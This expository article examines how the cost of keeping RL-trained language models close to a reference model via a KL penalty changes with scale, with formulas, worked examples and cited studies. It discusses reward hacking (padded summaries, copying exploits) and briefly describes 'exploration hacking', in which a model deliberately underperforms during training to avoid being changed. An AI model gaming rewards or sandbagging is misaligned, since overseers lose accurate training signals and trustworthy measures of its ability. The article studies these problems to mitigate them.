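# How the cost of keeping reinforcement learning close to a reference model changes with model scale

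## What it means to keep a model close to its reference during reinforcement learning

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers usually train it to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is rarely a perfect measure of what the developers want, and a model that trains hard on a flawed score can end up worse than it began. Many training recipes therefore add a term that keeps the model near its starting point. This term limits real improvements as well as false ones, and whether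 it limits real improvements more or less as models become larger and train for longer is an open question.

The *policy*, written π, is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a fixed model that training compares the policy against, usually a copy of the policy from just before reinforcement learning began. The *reward* r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x. The reward function may be a neural network or an ordinary program, depending on the application (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*).

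### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network trained on human judgements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applies this procedure to summaries of Reddit posts in three steps. First, people pick the better of two summaries of the same post. A *reward model* then learns to predict the log odds that a person would prefer a given summary. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

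The resulting reward model was good but consistently biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary with edits that also made it shorter, the largest reward model in that test, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training on such a reward favours longer summaries even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

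Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the learned reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The function might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution; *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also lists rule-based evaluators and executable tests. A verification function leaves less room for error than a learned model of human preferences, but models can still game it. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats reward gaming in coding environments as well documented in frontier models.

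In both settings, the algorithm maximises a number, the *proxy reward*, while the designers care about something else, the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* means earning proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not want.

### The objective and its solution

With the usual restraint in place, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

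The outer average runs over the training prompts. The inner one is the expected proxy reward, and the last term is the penalty, whose weight β the developers choose. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's responses. If the reference gives a response probability 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.1, that response alone adds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 nats. A response that the policy stops producing adds nothing by itself. The penalty is therefore largest for text that the policy produces but the reference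 model would almost never have written.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives π* by dividing the objective by −β, which turns maximising into minimising and leaves the KL divergence between π and π*, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy.

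Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by 1.65 when β is 2, by 2.72 when β is 1 and by 7.39 when β is 0.5. Lambert calls the result a reward-tilted reference in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

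At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the reference gave them. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the same solution for the all-or-nothing rewards of RLVR. There, every correct answer to a prompt becomes more likely by the same factor, so the policy keeps the reference's preferences among correct answers. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. Language models seldom assign an exact zero, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small, and a policy that learns from its own samples will hardly ever generate such a sequence. Tang and colleagues also prove that, at the optimum, the reward minus β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the difference in reward between any two responses equals the difference in their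 penalties.

Real training only approximates π*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) measured the shortfall on a toy task in which a sentiment classifier supplied a known reward. After two million training continuations, the policies earned clearly less reward than the best attainable at the same KL divergence, and further training closed most of the gap. Implementation also introduces errors, because programs usually estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the reward arrives at the end of a response and the penalty is spread over its tokens. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), an unbiased estimator of the divergence can still produce biased gradients, depending on where the algorithm uses it. Two runs with the same nominal β may therefore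 optimize slightly different objectives.

β also does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they instead set a target KL divergence, 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another, and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below.

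### A worked example

Suppose a model must summarize an article and can give only three responses: a vague summary, an accurate one, and a padded one that is long and full of details not in the article. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model overrates length and scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the padded summary is a hack.

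At β = 2, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.700, 0.412 and 0.136. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.248, gives the first trained policy in the table.

| | Vague | Accurate | Padded | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
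| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 1.38 | −0.17 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then falls. The true reward peaks near β = 2.15, when the policy is only 0.045 nats from the reference. For any β below about 1.18, the trained policy has a lower true reward than the model it started from. Without a penalty, the policy would eventually put all its probability on the padded summary, and its true reward would be −1.

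The penalty contains no information about which response is the hack. At β = 2 the padded summary has more than doubled its share while the accurate one has grown by a third, because the padded one has the higher proxy reward. The padded summary's share stays low because its starting probability was low. A penalty that would stop a rare hack will therefore fail to stop one that the reference model already produces fairly often.

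### What closeness is supposed to protect

Developers expect three protections from a policy that stays near its reference, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One purpose of the penalty is to guard against reward hacking. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues give this as a reason for the penalty, which stops the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. They trained policies with different values of the penalty coefficient β and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

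Staying close to the reference did not prevent every exploit. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers with the penalty in place, and the resulting policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so the policy could presumably copy most of the time while staying close to it.

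Staying close to the reference also helps preserve what the model learned in earlier training, including general knowledge and, if the reference has had safety training, the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning on a narrow task can overwrite these because the reward may not account for them. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes β as a guard against drifting too far from a reference that may be a generalist. This protection is indirect, since the objective averages the divergence over the training prompts. A policy that stays close to the reference on mathematics problems may still respond differently to a request for help with a weapon.

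The KL penalty also keeps text readable. Ziegler and colleagues made this part of the task definition, asking people to judge only the style of a continuation and relying on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They write that maximising the sentiment score without constraint would lead to incoherent text.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this kind of failure would occur even with a perfect reward. If training maximises reward and nothing else, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, so the model repeats itself. They call this distribution collapse and cite loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a task such as translation needs only one output, because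 it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often a poor one.

Their account treats the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, an updated belief about which responses are good. Training then becomes a search for the parameters that best approximate that posterior. This view distinguishes two failures that are easy to confuse. The reward can misstate what people want, which makes π* the wrong target, or training can approximate π* badly. The padded summaries above are entirely the first kind of failure, because π* was calculated exactly in that example.

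Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal takes the reward model as given and does not explain the empirical finding that reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. It also offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. Without a rule for choosing β, we can't use the Bayesian account to predict whether a larger model should have a smaller β.

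### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained small recurrent networks to write melodies and to generate molecules as strings of characters. It rewarded melodies for following rules of music theory, but those rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, so it also penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the network trained on real music. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to open-ended conversation. The policy chose among 20,000 words and had to learn from a fixed batch of past chats, without being able to test new replies. The penalty biased it towards realistic replies that were likely to appear in the batch.

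Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons and applied both to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Stiennon and colleagues scaled the method to 6.7 billion parameters. Lambert writes in his book that most RLHF implementations include a KL term as of 2026, although many RLVR recipes now omit it.

### The cost, and four meanings of scale

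*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that the KL term helps to prevent incoherent output but also limits how far the policy can move, which hinders progress when a good solution lies far from the reference. The *regularisation cost* is the performance lost, at a stated level of safety, because the policy stays close to the reference.

The example of the three summaries shows why that definition needs its condition about safety. Suppose the developers will tolerate padded summaries in at most 11% of cases. The policy with β = 2 meets this limit and has a true reward of 0.22. A policy that met the same limit by other means, and was otherwise unconstrained, could write accurate summaries the remaining 89% of the time, for a true reward of 0.78. The regularisation cost is the difference, 0.56. Comparing β = 2 with no penalty at all would make the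 penalty look like a pure benefit, because the unpenalised policy hacks every time.

Keeping a model close to its reference can also slow its learning. AISI asks whether a KL constraint, among other methods, could prevent *exploration hacking* without hurting sample efficiency too much. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately underperforms during training so that training will not change it. If the constraint did reduce sample efficiency, the model would need more training data and computation to reach the same final ability.

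The *alignment tax* is the ability that a model loses through safety or preference training. It differs from the regularisation cost, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that a larger one partly reduced forgetting, although averaging model parameters gave a much better trade-off between alignment and forgetting. The stronger penalty lowered the alignment tax, but it would ordinarily raise the regularisation cost by leaving the policy less room to earn reward. A claim that "alignment gets cheaper with scale" may concern either quantity, and evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

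Scale is just as ambiguous. It can mean the number of parameters in the policy, which is what most people mean when they call a model large, or the amount of reinforcement learning, counted in training steps or sampled responses. More training brings the policy closer to π*, which may be far from the reference when β is small.

Scale can also mean the length of the task or answer. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so divergence from the reference accumulates with length. A policy that diverges by an average of 0.01 nats per token would diverge by 0.24 nats over the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues used, and by 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The same limit on total divergence would therefore allow much less change per token in the longer text.

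The effect of keeping a model close to its reference also depends on the quality of the reward. If the reward model in the example scored the padded summary correctly, at −1, then lowering β from 2 to 0.5 would raise the true reward from 0.33 to 0.72 and make padded summaries rarer. The tighter constraint would then only do harm. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

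The question is whether, at equal safety, the regularisation cost grows, shrinks or stays constant as the policy gains parameters, as training lengthens, as answers lengthen, and as the reward improves. Experiments often change more than one of these at a time. Stiennon and colleagues compared policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger policy won more human comparisons, but each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from a better policy and how much from a better reward model. Outside the laboratory, the policy and the reward may not improve together. AISI warns that as capabilities increase, models can produce code and scientific analysis that people have neither the time nor the skill to evaluate accurately. In that case, the reward could get worse relative to the policy as the policy improves.

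Everyday experience with newer models doesn't show which explanation is right either. A forum post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, notes that a kind of failure common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s is rare in language models, and lists greater scale, training to imitate humans, and the particular objectives of modern reinforcement learning as possible causes. If scale is the cause, larger models should need a weaker penalty. But if it is imitation, the protection comes from the reference model, and a policy of any size could lose it by moving far enough away.

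## How to compare the cost between models of different sizes

Researchers usually study the regularisation cost by plotting performance against KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew the best-known plots of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and recorded both scores as the policies moved away from their starting point. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell.

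### Reading the cost from the plot

Measuring the regularisation cost takes two curves per model, one for performance and one for safety, because the gold curve's single score mixes how well a policy does the task with how often it cheats. The safety measure could be the *hacking rate*, the share of responses that earn their reward through a hack. Researchers set a limit on the hacking rate, then find the best-performing policy on the curves that stays within it. The cost is the gap between that policy's performance and the model's ceiling, which is the best performance the model could reach within the same limit without being kept close to the reference model. The ceiling isn't on the curves, so it has to come from a separate run, for instance one that has no penalty and uses a reward whose known loopholes the researchers have closed.

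A point on the plot can be a snapshot from the middle of a run or the end of a run, with a different β for each run. The two were interchangeable in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A larger penalty only made the run settle earlier along that curve, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, so a study should state which kind of point it plots.

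### Three comparisons that disagree

This table uses made-up numbers for a small and a large model, each trained at three values of β on tasks whose reward has a loophole. "Tasks solved" counts only solutions that don't exploit the loophole. The ceiling on tasks solved, when hacking is held to 2% by other means, is 60% for the small model and 80% for the large one.

| Model | β | KL (nats) | Tasks solved | Hacking rate | Points below ceiling |
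|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 5 | 47% | 1% | 13 |
| Small | 0.05 | 10 | 52% | 2% | 8 |
| Small | 0.02 | 20 | 56% | 5% | 4 |
| Large | 0.10 | 2 | 66% | 2% | 14 |
| Large | 0.05 | 5 | 72% | 5% | 8 |
| Large | 0.02 | 10 | 76% | 12% | 4 |

At equal β, say 0.05, the small and large models both fall 8 points short, so the cost appears not to depend on size. At an equal KL divergence of 10 nats, the small model falls 8 points short and the large one 4, so the cost appears to shrink with size. At an equal hacking rate of 2%, the small model falls 8 points short and the large one 14, so the cost grows with size.

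Only the comparison at equal safety measures how much performance a model loses to reach a given level of safety. At 10 nats, the large model loses less performance but hacks six times as often. If its hacking rates had been 0.5%, 1% and 2% instead of 2%, 5% and 12%, its performance loss at a 2% hacking rate would drop from 14 points to 4, reversing the conclusion. The results at equal β and equal KL would not change, because those comparisons don't use hacking rates.

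Comparing models at equal β is useful to a developer who copies a setting from a small model to a large one, and comparing them at equal KL shows how much each model gains from a given amount of movement. Comparing them at equal safety has a weakness too, because the measured hacking rate is only as good as the detector. If the large model's hacks are harder to spot, its true rate could be 6% when the measured rate is 2%, and the test would understate its cost.

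### Why equal β is unreliable

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the KL penalty coefficient β only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Learned reward models' scores have no natural unit, and Gao and colleagues had to recentre and rescale their models' scores to make them comparable. If each policy trains against a reward model of its own size, the strength of the constraint can therefore differ between policies even when β is the same.

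All-or-nothing rewards avoid the problem of units but not the problem of comparison. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that are correct. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimal one is about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

With the same β and the same reward, the optimum is then about 2.8 times as far from the reference model for a small model that starts at p = 0.5 as for a large model that starts at p = 0.9. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt and normalises their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives a distance of about 1/(2β²) for these normalised rewards, whatever the value of p. Switching to GRPO at the same β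 therefore puts the optimum 4 times as far away at p = 0.5 and 11 times as far away at p = 0.9.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most one half, so the division at least doubles the reward's weight against the KL penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), on a trajectory planner trained with a variant of GRPO, describes how the penalty dominates and suppresses improvement if developers choose its coefficient β with the division in place and then remove the division.

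The comparison also depends on where the program applies the KL penalty. GRPO adds its KL estimate directly to the loss, whereas PPO puts the penalty in the reward (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). If a GRPO program puts the penalty in the reward, the normalisation divides the penalty too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this multiplies the penalty's intended weight by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the success rate. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.9 and about 10 at p = 0.99. A model that starts with a higher success rate would therefore be more tightly constrained from the first step, and the constraint would tighten further as its success rate rose.

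### Why equal KL is unreliable too

Setting the KL divergence directly would remove these problems of scale, but two policies with the same divergence from the reference model can behave very differently. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while very small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially.

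A policy can exceed a KL budget of 1 nat through a harmless change, or stay within it while learning an exploit. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a phrase that the reference uses once in a thousand answers, and otherwise writes as the reference would after that phrase. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, although the substance of its answers may be the same. Now suppose another policy changes its behaviour on only one prompt in a thousand, where it always produces an exploit to which the reference gave a probability of one in a million. Averaged over all prompts, its KL divergence is 0.001 × ln 1,000,000, or about 0.014 nats.

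Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. They conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

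*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar gap between two ways of training the same model. On a summarisation task with a Pythia 1B policy, raising β kept KL divergence lower but limited exploration. A method that suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward than any β in the sweep, at a moderate KL divergence. The paper attributes this to the penalty controlling how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

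Models of different sizes may change in different ways within the same KL budget. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, but comparing other models at equal KL assumes that something similar holds for them. Answer length also complicates the comparison, since KL sums over tokens and a larger model may write longer or shorter answers.

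### How errors in estimating KL change the constraint

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, so programs estimate it from samples. The log-ratio for one sampled response or token is ℓ = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Three estimators are common, and their properties depend on whether a program only computes the estimate or also differentiates it to update the model.

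| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ℓ | Correct | Zero |
| K2 | ℓ²/2 | Biased | Correct |
| K3 | ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1 | Correct | That of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π) |

K1 is the simplest estimator, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it has high variance and can give a negative value, which is impossible for the true KL divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, which helps explain its popularity.

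The errors in the last column arise because automatic differentiation of a sampled loss captures only part of how the model's parameters affect the KL divergence. It captures the change in each response's log-ratio but misses the change in which responses the model produces. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that for K1 the captured part of the gradient averages to zero, so using K1 as a loss adds noise and no constraint, whatever the value of β. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same properties for all three estimators. Using K1 inside the reward works because the algorithm then makes responses with a high log-ratio less probable.

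K3 in the loss does constrain the policy, but towards a different optimum. For whole responses, Tang and Munos give it as

$$\pi^{*}_{\mathrm{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example of the three summaries, the ordinary penalty gave the padded summary a probability of 11% at β = 2 and 52% at β = 0.5. With the reversed divergence, the same values of β give it 16% and 71%. Real programs usually apply K3 token by token, which also ignores the effect of each token on those that follow, so their optimum need not match this formula exactly.

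A further error appears when the responses come from a slightly older copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's KL term then lacks a factor correcting for the difference between the older and current policies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds this correction to K3 and reports that the uncorrected gradient could give some tokens disproportionately large weights and destabilise training.

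These errors seem to matter more the further the policy moves from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. At β = 0.001, the correct gradient and the K3 loss produced similar curves of performance against KL. They suggest that the policy had stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the K3 loss made little progress. The second experiment had no reward to maximise, so it is only indirect evidence about long reinforcement-learning runs.

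*A Comedy of Estimators* also found differences in ordinary reinforcement learning when it trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and K1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. The two stable combinations were K1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, and K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored a relative 6.21% higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama the advantages were 15.94% and 3.65%. These gaps are between runs with the same model and nominal β, so a difference of similar size between a small and a large model could come from the software alone.

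In the same experiments, a higher β lowered performance in both stable arrangements. This effect could reverse when training was *asynchronous*, meaning the model learned from responses written by copies several updates old. Such runs became unstable without a penalty, and both stable arrangements steadied them. Developers often use asynchronous training for large runs because it saves time. If only the larger models in a comparison train this way, the penalty may appear to hurt their performance less because it also reduces the instability that asynchronous training causes.

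### What a valid test needs

A valid test has to train every policy size at every penalty strength β. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied both, but in separate sweeps. The first trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters at a single β. It used the preferences of an AI judge and online DPO, a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the reference model. The second varied β from 0.1 to 0.002 at a single policy size. The smallest β gave the highest peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator, 1122 on the Elo scale used for chess players, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. The results cannot show whether loosening the constraint would have helped a policy of a different size more or less.

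Their study also illustrates why performance alone isn't enough. At the highest-rated checkpoint of one 4-billion-parameter policy, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The researchers decline to draw a precise frontier of quality against KL because they did not evaluate safety systematically and their surviving KL values had been smoothed.

A comparison would need at least three policy sizes, since two cannot show whether a trend is curved, and about four penalty strengths, each with several random seeds. Three seeds would make 36 runs, plus runs without a penalty to estimate the best performance each size can reach. All runs should use the same reward, prompts, algorithm and KL estimator, and researchers should measure the KL divergence each policy actually reaches, both per response and per token. An independent evaluator should score performance. Separate tests should measure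 reward hacking and the loss of earlier safety training, and researchers should check the detectors' accuracy at every size.

Researchers should set the safety limits before looking at the results, then measure each model's performance at the point where its curve meets those limits. They should report the cost both in points and as a share of the model's possible gain, because losing 8 points matters more when the possible gain is 10 than when it is 40. If a model exceeds a limit even at the largest β tested, they should test a larger β rather than extrapolate the curve, because extrapolating would assume the result they are trying to measure.

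## Why a stronger starting model may need to move less

Stronger models may lose less performance by staying close to their reference, mainly because they already give good answers fairly often. Reinforcement learning then has less to change, so the policy can do well even under a tight constraint. A short calculation quantifies this for tasks with right and wrong answers.

### The shortest distance to a given success rate

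Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and developers want a policy that does so with probability q. Many policies have that success rate. They differ in how they share out probability among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. For any of them, the KL divergence from the reference splits into three parts:

$$\Big[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big]\;+\;q\,D_{\text{correct}}\;+\;(1-q)\,D_{\text{wrong}}$$

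D_correct is the divergence between policy and reference among correct answers, and D_wrong is the divergence among wrong answers. Neither can be negative, and both are zero when the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities within each group. The part in square brackets is therefore the least KL divergence that a success rate of q requires.

The optimal policy π* attains this minimum, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same formula, along with the penalty coefficient that produces a success rate of q:

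$$\beta=\frac{1}{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The table applies both formulas to three starting models. Its last column gives the highest success rate each model could reach on a budget of 0.23 nats.

| Starting success rate | Least KL for 90% | β that gives 90% | Least KL for 100% | Best success rate at 0.23 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.82 nats | 0.15 | 4.61 nats | 13% |
| 30% | 0.79 nats | 0.33 | 1.20 nats | 63% |
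| 60% | 0.23 nats | 0.56 | 0.51 nats | 90% |

The model that starts at 60% needs about a seventeenth of the movement that the model starting at 1% needs, and it can get there under a penalty nearly four times as strong. On the same small budget, the weakest model falls 87 points short of a perfect score and the strongest falls 10 points short. If a perfect score is the ceiling for all three, the cost of the budget shrinks sharply as the starting model improves. (The same arithmetic applies to hacks, which also come within reach more easily once the reference produces them more often.)

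Dymetman concludes from the third column that a developer who keeps β fixed across starting models of different strength is targeting a different success rate for each. He suggests choosing the success rate instead, estimating p from a batch of the reference model's answers, and calculating β from those two values.

The fourth column shows the limit as β approaches zero, where the minimum KL becomes −ln p. In this limit, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative odds unchanged. For a model that starts at 60%, the optimal policy is never more than 0.51 nats from the reference, however weak the penalty. With no penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the same reward, including one that always repeats a single answer. Even a very small penalty breaks the tie in favour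 of the filtered model, because it is the always-correct policy closest to the reference.

### A bound for graded rewards

Reward models usually give graded scores, for which there is a more general limit. If the policy is K nats from the reference, its average reward can exceed the reference's by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

where σ measures how widely rewards vary among the reference model's own responses. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the square-root growth found in earlier experiments is a ceiling of this kind. It holds for every policy, so no better training algorithm can get past it. At 2 nats the largest possible gain is 2σ, and doubling that gain takes 8 nats.

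The proof is short and starts from the penalised objective. Measure rewards from their average under the reference, and call the policy's gain G. Its score on the objective is G − βK. No policy can score higher than π*, whose score is β times the logarithm of the constant Z that normalises it, so

$$G-\beta K\;\le\;\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\big]$$

where μ is the reference's average reward. Now assume that the rewards have light tails, meaning that the right-hand side is at most σ²/(2β) for every β. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly. Then G is at most βK + σ²/(2β), whatever β we choose. The choice β = σ/√(2K) makes the two terms equal and their sum as small as possible, which gives σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use essentially this proof for normally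 distributed rewards, and add a second limit that depends on the amount of preference data.

A strong model may have a small σ because nearly all of its answers are good and the best are only slightly better than the rest. If σ falls from 1 to 0.25, the maximum gain at 2 nats falls from 2 to 0.5. Keeping such a model close to its reference therefore sacrifices less potential gain at any budget.

If a strong model has a small spread, the constraint matters less, but the model must move further for the same gain. The bound implies that a gain of G requires at least G²/(2σ²) nats, so halving the spread σ quadruples the minimum movement.

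A small spread in rewards also doesn't always mean a strong model. A reference that is right 1% of the time has rewards with a standard deviation of only 0.10, because almost all of its answers are equally wrong. Putting 0.10 into the bound at 3.82 nats gives a maximum gain of 0.28. The table shows a gain of 0.89 at that distance, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

The problem is the assumption about tails, because a correct answer from this model is rare and lies ten standard deviations above the average. The smallest σ that satisfies the condition is about 0.33, more than three times the standard deviation, and with that value the bound allows a gain of 0.90. Mroueh gives a version of the bound for heavier tails, which adds a term proportional to K and so allows larger gains at a given distance. A weak model that occasionally gives very good answers can therefore improve a lot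 by moving away from the reference, and a tight limit on distance can prevent much of that improvement. For a model that is already right more than half the time, the standard deviation is a safe value of σ when the policy is improving.

Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training against the same reward model. This is consistent with the account above, but comparing two sizes isn't enough to tell whether a smaller spread was the reason.

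### Harder tasks can cancel the advantage

Both calculations hold the task fixed while the model improves, but developers have a reason to change the task too. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the group's average from each reward, so a prompt contributes nothing to the update if every answer in its group is wrong, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same happens if every answer is right. With groups of eight answers, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets an all-wrong group 92% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time gets an all-right group just as often.

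Training on tasks that a model has already mastered wastes computation. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that filters out overly easy or hard problems during training. At the start of each round, their method measures how many attempts the model needs to solve each problem, up to 256. It then chooses which range of difficulty to train on, moving towards problems at the limit of the model's ability as the model masters easier ones.

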